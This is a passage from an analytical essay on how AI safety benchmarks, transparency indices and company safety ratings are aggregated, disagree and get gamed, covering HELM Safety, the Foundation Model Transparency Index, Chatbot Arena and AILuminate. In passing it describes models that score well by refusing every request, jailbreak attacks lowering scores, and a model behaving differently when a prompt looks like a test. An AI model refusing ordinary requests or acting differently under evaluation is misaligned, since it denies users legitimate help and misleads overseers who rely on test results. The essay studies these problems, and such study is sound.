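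| OR-Bench-Hard | 90 | 0 |
| Average of all six | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| Average with half the weight on OR-Bench-Hard | 85 | 50 |
| Average of all six, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 68.3 | 100 |

The useless model wins the plain average because five benchmarks reward refusing and only one penalises it.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard after reversing OR-Bench-Hard so that it also gave credit for refusals. The reversal raised the mean correlation between the three benchmarks from −0.18 to 0.78. It also raised the correlation between a ranking based on 25 well-chosen items and the full ranking from 0.79 to 0.96. The reversed average is more consistent, but it measures strictness, so a model that refuses everything gets full marks. Statistics can show that benchmarks point in opposite directions, but someone still has to decide which direction is better.

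A model could also get a high mean score on HELM Safety by refusing every open-ended request. It would score 1 on HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team. If about half of XSTest's prompts are harmless and refusing them earns nothing, it would score about 0.5 there. With 0.95 on BBQ's multiple-choice questions, its mean would be about 0.89, higher than DeepSeek R1's and Grok-4's.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) found a similar conflict between refusal tests and content-moderation tests, which use a classifier to flag harmful text. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family behaved safely on 98–99% of newly generated attacks but scored only about 42% on one moderation test, because their refusals gave the classifier little to flag. When an aggregate mixed both kinds of test, its ranking of models was almost unrelated to how they handled the new attacks.

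A benchmark can avoid rewarding blanket refusal by giving credit only if the model also answers when it should. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, describes one called NESSiE that pairs a case where the model should withhold information with one where it should provide it. Its joint score counts only the pairs in which the model gets both cases right. A model that refuses everything would average 50% across the two kinds of case but have a joint score of zero.

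### One name for several measurements

People who average scores need at least to know what each one means. Solanke found that scores with the same familiar name, such as "accuracy" or "safety score", often differ in their judges, units and threat models (assumptions about what an attacker can do).

| Metric | What differs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, the share of real problems found | The judge | A language model compares findings with expert reports; a program checks for exact labels |
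| F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that were correct | The unit | Categories of harmful content; individual factual claims |
| Attack success rate | The threat model | Attackers who write prompts; attackers who first fine-tune the model |

"Safety score" also means different things in different benchmarks. In NESSiE it means that a model didn't reveal forbidden information, and in MedSafetyBench it is a weighted measure of medical safety, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other. Solanke gives many examples of this problem but hasn't counted how often it occurs across the catalogue.

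The same benchmark can measure different things depending on how it is run. The original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to its requests and uses its own classifier to judge the replies, whereas HELM sends the requests directly and uses different judges. Kaiyom and colleagues nevertheless describe HarmBench as a measure of how well jailbreaking techniques work. When they added automatically generated attacks to the prompts, the models' scores fell by an average of 25.9%.

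A metric can also have a flaw that readers can't see from its name. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of AI agents' actions and judge which are unsafe. Its headline metric is F1. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has perfect recall and 52.7% precision, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

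### From pass rates to risk

A benchmark's failure rate depends on which prompts its makers happened to write, so a 2% failure rate doesn't mean that a user has a 2% chance of harm. Yu and colleagues object to calling such figures probabilities. In safety engineering, a probability estimate accounts for uncertainty and for the conditions a system will face.

Yu and colleagues show how much the frequency of real requests matters, using two categories of request to Claude 3 Haiku. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones. After adjusting for how often real users make such requests, they estimated about one failure per 90,000 queries for self-harm and one per 15,000 for hate. The adjusted rate for hate is about six times the rate for self-harm, although the unadjusted rates differ by a factor of only about two.

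The number of users matters too. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both responded inadequately in 12.5% of scenarios involving a suicide attempt with injury. Because many more teenagers use ChatGPT, they estimated 46,200 such responses a month from the OpenAI model and 2,300 from the Anthropic one. These estimates are rough and rely on assumed usage, but a regulator deciding where to intervene first would need something like them, while a buyer choosing between the models could reasonably ignore the difference in monthly totals.

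### Do safety scores just track capability?

In 2024 many researchers worried that safety scores were rising simply because models were becoming more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting capability gains as progress on safety. The paper gives 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 general benchmarks, then correlates that score with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA and 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of moral norms.

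On other benchmarks, more capable models tended to score worse. The correlation between capability and score was −0.67 on a test of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. On BBQ, it was 0.77 for questions that give enough context to answer and −0.37 for ambiguous ones. HELM's version of BBQ includes both kinds of question and reports one accuracy figure.

Those models are now old, and later tests don't support a general rule. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to act dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability. Wang and colleagues studied up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that the correlation could depend on the metric. On R-Judge, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that models correctly recognised, calculated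 from the same answers, had a correlation of only 0.16.

Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample can mislead. With seven models, they saw an apparent trade-off between recognising safe records on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on AgentHarm, another benchmark for agents (a correlation of −0.64), but the correlation was close to zero (+0.02) with 18 models.

A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety either, since random scores would also have a low correlation. Agreement between two tests of the same behaviour is better evidence. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test. Both test whether models comply with harmful requests, so the correlation supports AgentHarm as a measure of that behaviour, not of safety in general. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm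 score of the 18 models but was the worst at recognising safe records on R-Judge.

### What an overall ranking can support

HELM's defenders can accept all of this and still use the mean. HELM Safety's makers chose its five benchmarks to cover different risks, so the mean can be a formative composite, a score whose parts need no common cause. Stewart and colleagues themselves write that a mixed score "can still rank overall safety, and for some purposes that is enough".

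That defence works for claims about the chosen mix of tests, but not for claims about one behaviour or about whether a model is safe:

| Claim | Does the mean support it? |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 did better overall than Grok-4 | Yes. GPT-5 did at least as well on all five benchmarks, so the weights don't matter |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro did better overall than Llama 4 Maverick | Only with suitable weights. Llama was slightly ahead on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests |
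| Gemini refuses harmful requests more often than Llama | No. This needs the refusal results on their own |
| A model with a mean of 0.98 is safe to release | No. Kaiyom and colleagues say that HELM Safety can't designate models as safe |

Llama would overtake Gemini if HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests each counted more than about 2.3 times as much as each of the other benchmarks. Someone who cares mainly about outright refusals might well choose weights like that.

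The mean could still help with an initial screening of vendors, provided that none had scored high by refusing everything, but it would be a poor guide for the hospital with a public chatbot. In 2024, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.91 on HELM's ordinary HarmBench test and GPT-4o mini scored 0.85. Under automated attack, Claude 3 Haiku's score fell to 0.63 and GPT-4o mini's only to 0.77.

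## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and disagreement between ratings

A buyer can compare how well Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini resist attacks only because someone published the results. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build into many products.

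The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Each indicator comes with notes on what a company has to disclose and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies, for a score out of 100.

Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the data, labour and computing power behind a model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. Training data acquisition has 12 indicators, so it counts for more than the model's risks and safeguards combined, which have five each. A company could score 90 without satisfying any of those ten indicators on risks and safeguards.

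### The same point for good and bad results

A developer earns a point on one of the risk indicators if it evaluates its model's risks before release and publishes the results. Alder, the imaginary developer whose model fails against seven in ten jailbreaks, would earn this point by publishing that figure. Birch, whose model resists most jailbreaks, would not earn it if it kept its results private. On another indicator, a developer earns a point for publishing how well its model's safeguards work, even if they hardly work.

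A point can even go to something that makes a model harder to control. Developers earn one for releasing their model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to drop its safeguards. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open-weight models fared worst in a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. In the Transparency Index, by contrast, the five developers with open-weight flagship models outscored the eight others in every domain. (Their lead comes from IBM and AI21 Labs, which average 81. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average 30, which is below the closed developers' 35.)

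A low score is just as easy to misread. Fortune (2023) reported that Hugging Face came second in the first edition with 53 points, despite scoring 0% on risk. The 0% meant only that Hugging Face hadn't disclosed the information needed to satisfy the risk indicators, not that its model was dangerous.

Disclosure still matters for safety, because outsiders can't find the flaws in a test if they don't know how the developer ran it. Wan and colleagues found that most companies publish evaluations, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap can inflate results, so a buyer has reason to be wary of the published results of all 13 companies, including IBM, which scored 95 on the index.

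### Why the average rose and fell

The average score has gone up by 21 points and then down by 17:

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Source of the information | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The index team's search of public documents | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies | Original 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Reports from 7 companies; the team's own research on 6 | Revised 100 |

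Much of the rise in 2024 was real. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators, although they did so because the index team had started asking them for reports. The new procedure also changed which companies were included in the average. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the team contacted 19 developers and 14 submitted reports. The five that didn't would probably have lowered the average.

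In 2025 the team scored companies whether or not they submitted a report, and added four new ones. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The nine companies that were also in the 2024 edition averaged 49, so without the newcomers the average would have fallen by 9 points instead of 17.

Even those 9 points don't measure a change in disclosure, because five participants from 2024 had left the index and the indicators had become harder to satisfy. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team tightened several indicators so that vague disclosures would no longer count, and added others on new developments. The share of contacted companies that submitted a report also dropped from 74% to 30%, and Wan and colleagues found that companies that write their own reports score considerably higher.

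Tracking individual companies removes the effect of companies joining or leaving the index, but not the other effects. Stanford University (2025) announced that Mistral had fallen from 55 to 18 and Meta from 60 to 31. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, which might account for some of its drop. Meta submitted one in both years, so its drop must have a different explanation. It could have disclosed less, or disclosed about as much and failed the stricter indicators. IBM and Writer raised their scores significantly under the new indicators, so the change in indicators didn't force every company's score down.

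AI21 Labs is a clearer example of a real decline in disclosure. In 2024 it disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these. Both editions of the index had indicators on these subjects.

There were good reasons to revise the indicators. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) planned from the start to adjust them as the field changed, and the new set covers subjects such as the overlap between training data and tests. But the team could also have scored the nine returning companies on the old indicators at least once. That would have taken up to 900 extra judgements, many of them easy, and would have shown how much of each company's change came from the new indicators. Without that comparison, I trust the ranking of companies within the 2025 edition much more than the claim that transparency has fallen by 17 points.

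### Six companies under several ratings

Other raters judge many of the same companies. The table below includes the Future of Life Institute's grades, SaferAI's scores from *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and one category from AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman. In that category, Stein-Perlman (2025) rates how well companies plan for dangerous capabilities arriving soon. The last column shows which companies have published a safety framework, according to METR's list, as all six pledged to do in Seoul in 2024.

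| Company | Transparency Index, Dec 2025 (rank of 13) | Future of Life Institute, Winter 2025 | Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 | SaferAI, Dec 2025 | AI Lab Watch, planning only, July 2025 | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4th | C+ | C+ | 34% | 14% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 7th | C+ | C | 33% | 0% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 5th (as Google) | C | C | 20% | 26% | Yes |
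| Meta | 9th | D | D+ | 21% | 0% | Yes |
| xAI | Joint last | D | F | 16% | 0% | Yes |
| Amazon | 6th | Not graded | Not graded | 18% | Not graded | Yes |

(SaferAI has revised its study since first publishing it, which lowered Anthropic's score from 35% to 34%.)

Two accurate summaries of Amazon's row can seem to contradict each other. Amazon published a framework, so a list of kept promises would mark its promise as "fulfilled". SaferAI gives the framework's contents 18%, which someone could fairly call weak. That score is also the median of the 12 companies in the study, so a reader who saw only the word "weak" might wrongly think Amazon was unusual.

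The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, uses its Seoul Commitment Tracker to rate whether these frameworks exist and how good they are. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the nonprofit found that companies had fallen short of their promises, but it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons.

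Other differences in the table are harder to explain. Google DeepMind has the highest planning score in AI Lab Watch, and OpenAI has a zero. The Future of Life Institute's closest domain to planning is Existential Safety, where OpenAI got a D+ in Summer 2026 and Google DeepMind got a D. That domain also covers safety research and monitoring of models inside the company, so the two raters may agree about the companies' plans and still rank them differently.

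### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have had this problem for years with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99.

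Credit agencies estimate something fairly clear, the probability that a borrower will default, and they use accounting standards that have converged over a century. ESG raters, like AI safety raters, have to interpret what good performance means, using reports that companies write largely as they please. The ESG agencies agreed least about governance, with an average correlation of 0.30, and governance is also a large part of most AI company ratings.

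To find out why the agencies disagreed, Berg and colleagues sorted their 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying. For each agency, they averaged the indicators in each category and then estimated the weights that best reproduced its published ratings. They could then divide the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
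| Scope | One agency counts lobbying and another ignores it | 38% |
| Measurement | One judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Weight | Both cover labour practices and lobbying, but one gives labour practices more weight | 6% |

Most of the disagreement came from agencies assessing the same aspect of the same company and reaching different conclusions. A common set of weights would have removed very little of it, although arguments about ratings are often about weights.

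The shares depend partly on how Berg and colleagues defined the categories. If they had matched only identical indicators, the agencies would have had nothing in common and all the disagreement would have counted as scope. They repeated the analysis with categories from an accounting standards board and got consistent results.

They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after accounting for which company and category the agency was rating. The same could happen on the Future of Life Institute's panel, where reviewers know which company they are grading. In Summer 2026, Google DeepMind got a better grade than Meta in all six domains. It may well be better at all six, but a favourable overall impression could also have raised its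 grades.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

SaferAI rates Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind (21% to 20%), whereas the institute rated Google DeepMind higher (2.01 to 1.32).

At least 85% of the institute's 0.69-point gap between Google DeepMind and Meta comes from domains that SaferAI did not study, such as current harms and information sharing. SaferAI scored only the text of safety frameworks, which is the subject of one of the institute's six domains. Google DeepMind got a C in that domain and Meta got a C-. Allowing for how the institute rounds its grades, this difference can contribute at most 0.1 points to the gap.

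But the two raters also disagree about the frameworks themselves, and a difference in scope is less likely to explain that. The cause could be how they measure. SaferAI gives less credit for discretionary wording, which it found more of in Google DeepMind's framework, and it credited Meta for modelling how its models could lead to catastrophe. The institute's reviewers may have read the same passages differently.

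Weights could also be the cause. These are SaferAI's scores for its four dimensions, which it weights equally:

| Dimension | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 12% |

Google DeepMind would overtake Meta if risk treatment counted for more than about 32% of the total, instead of 25%, and the other dimensions shared the rest equally. A reviewer who cared somewhat more about safeguards than about governance could accept all of SaferAI's scores and still rank Google DeepMind above Meta. Because the institute's reviewers don't publish their weights, nobody outside the panel can tell whether this happened.

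SaferAI and the institute may also have disagreed because they graded different documents. SaferAI's scores date from December 2025, while the institute collected evidence until June 2026, by which time both companies had published fuller frameworks. Berg and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing ratings from a single year.

Nobody can yet calculate shares like 56% and 38% for AI ratings, because estimating an agency's weights takes ratings of hundreds of companies, and the institute grades nine. Readers can still look for the source of a particular disagreement, such as the one over Google DeepMind and Meta. AI Lab Watch also scores Google DeepMind above Meta, at 20% to 5% overall. SaferAI attributes this to AI Lab Watch's broader scope, which includes safety research and the documents companies publish with their models.

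### When raters share their evidence

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic's safety framework first and OpenAI's second among the companies they both rated. The two ratings weren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used evidence that SaferAI supplied, although its own reviewers decide the grades.

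Suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of overlooking an important passage in a framework. If two such researchers search the document independently, the chance that both miss the passage is 1%. If the second relies on the first one's notes, the chance is close to 10%. Their ratings would then agree, but the agreement would be little evidence that the ratings are correct.

The ratings could also share a blind spot. SaferAI acknowledges that its criteria assess whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could get credit for defining a threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model. The institute's reviewers can notice this, but their indicators make it easier to miss.

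An independent second rating would be especially useful for G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates. G42 came third in SaferAI's study with 24%, and SaferAI discloses in the study that it helped write G42's framework. The score may be fair, but a second rating based on SaferAI's indicators would do little to confirm it.

The institute also uses AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research and adds newer papers and companies the list doesn't cover. If AI Lab Watch overlooked a company's research, that company could lose marks in both ratings.

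Shared evidence doesn't explain the institute's overall ranking of the top companies, though. Without the two domains that rely on the other two raters, the Summer 2026 letter grades average 2.83 for Anthropic, 2.25 for OpenAI and 2.18 for Google DeepMind, the same order as before. The Transparency Index adds some support for ranking Anthropic above OpenAI, at least on disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI satisfied only two indicators that Anthropic didn't, one on rewards for reporting flaws and one on how long the company keeps users' data.

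### The case for several ratings

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against resolving disagreement between ESG ratings by adopting a single official rating, because it would lock in an imperfect measure and discourage anyone from developing a better one. They also found that ESG ratings contain useful information despite the noise, especially about the relationship with stock returns.

The argument seems at least as strong for AI safety, where people disagree about which harms matter most. Meta, for example, ranks fourth of 12 in SaferAI's study and ninth of 13 in the Transparency Index. A reader who knows what each rating covers learns from the two together that Meta's framework is relatively explicit but that the company discloses little about how it builds its models.

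Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon point out that conflicting ratings also give companies mixed signals about what to improve, so companies may improve less. Berg (2025), in *Aggregate Confusion*, sensibly suggests that companies report in a standard way while raters remain free to interpret the reports differently. AI companies, for example, might all have to publish results from the same tests in the same format. Raters would then argue less about what a company had done and more about whether it was good enough.

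Several ratings inform people better than one only if readers can find out why they conflict. Otherwise, a reader who sees Meta near the top of one list and near the bottom of another may dismiss both or just pick the one they prefer. SaferAI makes its ratings fairly easy to check by publishing a score, the supporting quotations and its reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion. Stanford's team publishes the indicators and the reports behind its scores.

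AI Lab Watch lets readers click on any score to see the details. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the current version, Stein-Perlman admitted not feeling great about the numbers and called the site mostly "a collection of information". One reader objected that the design put the scores first, and a reply defended them as "much better than nothing". Both have a point. Few people would visit a site that contained only the information, but readers who look only at the scores can't tell why Google DeepMind gets 26% for planning and OpenAI gets 0%.

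Raters could also explain why they disagree with each other. SaferAI's study includes a paragraph on why it ranks Meta above Google DeepMind when AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute do the opposite. The institute's report lists related ratings and says what it borrows from them, but doesn't explain the differences in results. A short note beside each company's grade would be enough. For Meta, the institute could say whether its reviewers read the company's framework differently from SaferAI or gave more weight to risk treatment.

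## Gaming of leaderboards and safety grades

When raters explain their scores, companies learn how to raise them. Much of what they do with that knowledge may be worthwhile, but some of it is gaming, which means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure.

A developer can also raise a score in good faith without making its model safer. Suppose a benchmark contains only blunt requests for harmful information. One developer trains its model to refuse blunt requests and believes this makes the model safe, so it is honestly optimising a poor measure. Another obtains the test questions and trains its model on the answers, which is gaming. Both models might get the same score and be equally easy to jailbreak, but the honest developer would learn of its mistake from a better benchmark, while the other would try to game that one too.

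### Goodhart's law

*Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the general problem to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this happens, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Safety example |
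|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure contains error, so the top scorer was probably lucky | A buyer picks the best of fifty models, and it does worse on new prompts |
| Extremal | The measure follows the goal only within the usual range | Refusing more questions about suicide methods is usually safer, but a model that refuses every mention of suicide turns away people looking for a helpline |
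| Causal | Changing the measure doesn't change the goal, although the two go together | Companies with large safety teams write longer policies, but padding a policy doesn't enlarge the team |
| Adversarial | Somebody manipulates the measure | A developer submits a specially guarded model for testing and sells a different one |

Only the adversarial variant always involves gaming. A company that pads its policy may sincerely think length matters, and the buyer with fifty models has done nothing wrong. The buyer can correct for luck. If half the variance in the scores is error, a model that scored 10 points above average will probably score about 5 points above average on new prompts.

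How badly a measure fails depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, choosing high scorers still helps, though less than the scores suggest. If huge errors are common enough compared with real differences in the goal, the highest scorers can be worse than those just below them. Luck on a thousand prompts produces the milder kind of error, but a trick that makes an automatic judge accept any reply could produce a huge one, so raters have most reason to look for tricks among their best scores.

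### Paying for the cheapest point

A published scoring formula can misdirect effort even when nobody cheats. Suppose an index gives half its weight to the quality of a company's written policy and half to its model's resistance to jailbreaks. A developer scores 50 on both and has €600,000 to spend. Raising the policy score by one point costs €20,000 in lawyers' time, while raising the jailbreak-resistance score by one point costs €60,000 in research and training.

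| Where the money goes | Policy | Jailbreaks | Weighted sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on policy | 80 | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| All on jailbreaks | 50 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| Equal gains on both | 57.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 |

A developer gets the highest weighted sum by spending its whole budget on the indicator that adds the most to the sum per euro, which here is policy. Jailbreaks would need more than three quarters of the weight to change that. If the index used the lowest indicator score instead of the weighted sum, the developer would be led to spend €450,000 of its €600,000 on jailbreaks.

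This isn't necessarily gaming, since the developer may end up with a much better policy. But an index maker who considered the two indicators equally important probably didn't intend for the developer to fund work on only one. Vague weights, such as those of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, at least make the calculation harder.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about gaming concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by human preference, not safety. Visitors enter a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, turns these "battles" into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to estimate skill from paired contests. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their battles.

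In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million battles involving 243 models. They found that some developers tested many unreleased variants on the site and could withhold the scores of all but the one they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, Google had 10 private variants in the main arena and Meta had 27, shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after Cohere's model seemed to appear in too few battles.

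Testing many variants pays even if all of them are equally good. Let μ be their true score and σ the typical error in a measured score. The best of n measured scores is then, on average,

μ + σ × e(n),

where e(n) is the expected largest value among n random draws from a standard normal distribution. For battles between evenly matched models, σ is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. That gives these average gains:

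| Variants tested | e(n) | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

A developer with 27 variants and 1,000 votes on each would tend to rank above a rival whose single model was really 15 points better.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the margins of error overlap, and luck alone would produce a gap that large in more than a quarter of such pairs. But a developer that publishes only its best result benefits from that luck.

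### How large is the advantage?

Singh and colleagues also simulated the strategy. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table above. In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the scores would vary, and mixes luck with real differences between variants.

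LMArena has the stronger argument about the size of the gain. Picking the best of 10 equally good variants would add 100 points only if each score had an error of about 65 points, several times the error implied by the votes. Still, a gain of a dozen points can move a model up a few places on a crowded leaderboard.

Scores can also differ because the variants really differ. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model that did well on different benchmarks, one scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The leaderboard's operators see no harm in choosing the better version. The Decoder quotes them as saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This defence is fair if the developer releases the version that voters liked and readers treat the score only as a measure of preference.

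Meta's Llama 4 failed the first of those conditions. The leaderboard score was for an experimental version that Meta had customised to appeal to voters and that readers couldn't download. Whatever Meta intended, this is hard to distinguish from gaming. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the publicly available version to the leaderboard and promised to update their policies.

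Developers also had unequal access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that scores in the arena itself would double. It does suggest that training on arena data can make a model much better at arena-style prompts without making it much better at other tasks.

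### What the operators agreed to change

LMArena rejects the charge of favouritism. It says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity. In response, it planned to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, to mark retired models, and to label a released model's score "provisional" if its developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

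Fresh votes are a good remedy because luck in the old votes doesn't carry over to them, but they work best if the old votes are thrown away. Suppose a developer tests 10 equally good variants with 2,000 votes each. The winner's score would start about 12 points too high, and averaging in 2,000 fresh votes would still leave it about 6 points too high. A developer with exactly 10 variants would also avoid the label.

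Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants a developer can test at once, perhaps at three. With 1,000 votes per variant, a cap of three would cut the average gain from luck to about 9 points. LMArena's list of plans includes neither change.

The same trick works on safety benchmarks, where it is harder to notice. A developer can privately run a public benchmark on every version of a model and report the best result, and no new votes will later lower that score, as they can on a leaderboard.

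### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has stronger protection against gaming. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe a test of general-purpose chatbots in 12 hazard categories:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- **Non-physical:** non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy and intellectual property.
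- **Contextual:** sexual content, and specialised advice without a disclaimer.

A set of AI evaluators judges whether each reply violates the benchmark's rules, and the grade depends on the share of replies that do. Most grades are relative to a reference system, which is based on the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Its score is the worse of their two scores. The last column below uses a hypothetical reference system that gives violating replies to 2% of prompts.

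| Grade | Rule | Violating replies if the reference has 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violating, whatever the reference does | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's rate | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 6% or more |

A company can't lower this standard by releasing a bad small model, because only the best two count. But the standard can rise. If the reference rate of violating replies fell from 2% to 1%, an unchanged chatbot with a rate of 1.6% would drop from Good to Fair.

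MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives English results for 15 systems, all built on models from 2024. Four were graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none was Excellent. Two Mistral models rose from Fair to Good when MLCommons tested them with output moderation, which screens replies before users see them. The higher grade reflects a real improvement for customers who switch moderation on, but it would mislead those who don't.

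The overall grade pools the replies from all hazard categories. If each category had 1,000 prompts, a chatbot could give violating replies to 100 prompts about child sexual exploitation and to no other prompts. Its overall rate would be 0.83%, which would be graded Very Good if the reference system's rate were 2%. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, and the problem would be obvious there.

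The safety benchmark is still at version 1.0. MLCommons has published results in English and French, and has a separate draft jailbreak benchmark at version 0.5. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the AILuminate benchmarks together have covered 109 models.

### What hidden prompts can and can't prevent

MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts per language and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test. It also keeps secret how it combines the evaluators' verdicts, so that nobody can use the method to engineer a perfect score.

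| Kind of gaming | Do hidden prompts prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Training on the official prompts | Mostly |
| Training on the practice prompts until the model handles only that style well | No, though a much worse official result would expose some of it |
| Learning which phrases satisfy the evaluators | No |
| Refusing everything | No |
| Submitting many variants and publishing one | No |
| Behaving differently when a prompt looks like a test | No |

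A developer that hosts its own model can collect all the prompts sent to it during a test, an advantage that Singh and colleagues describe on Chatbot Arena. MLCommons also tested some systems through their developers' servers, so an official prompt may not stay hidden from those developers after its first use unless they agree not to keep it.

As on HELM Safety, a chatbot could score well by refusing every prompt. It would be graded Excellent, because only violating replies count against it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a safety index on 1 December that closes this gap by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type. The index's score combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, and gives more weight to the first. However, four of the index's five evaluations are public, so developers could train on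 them.

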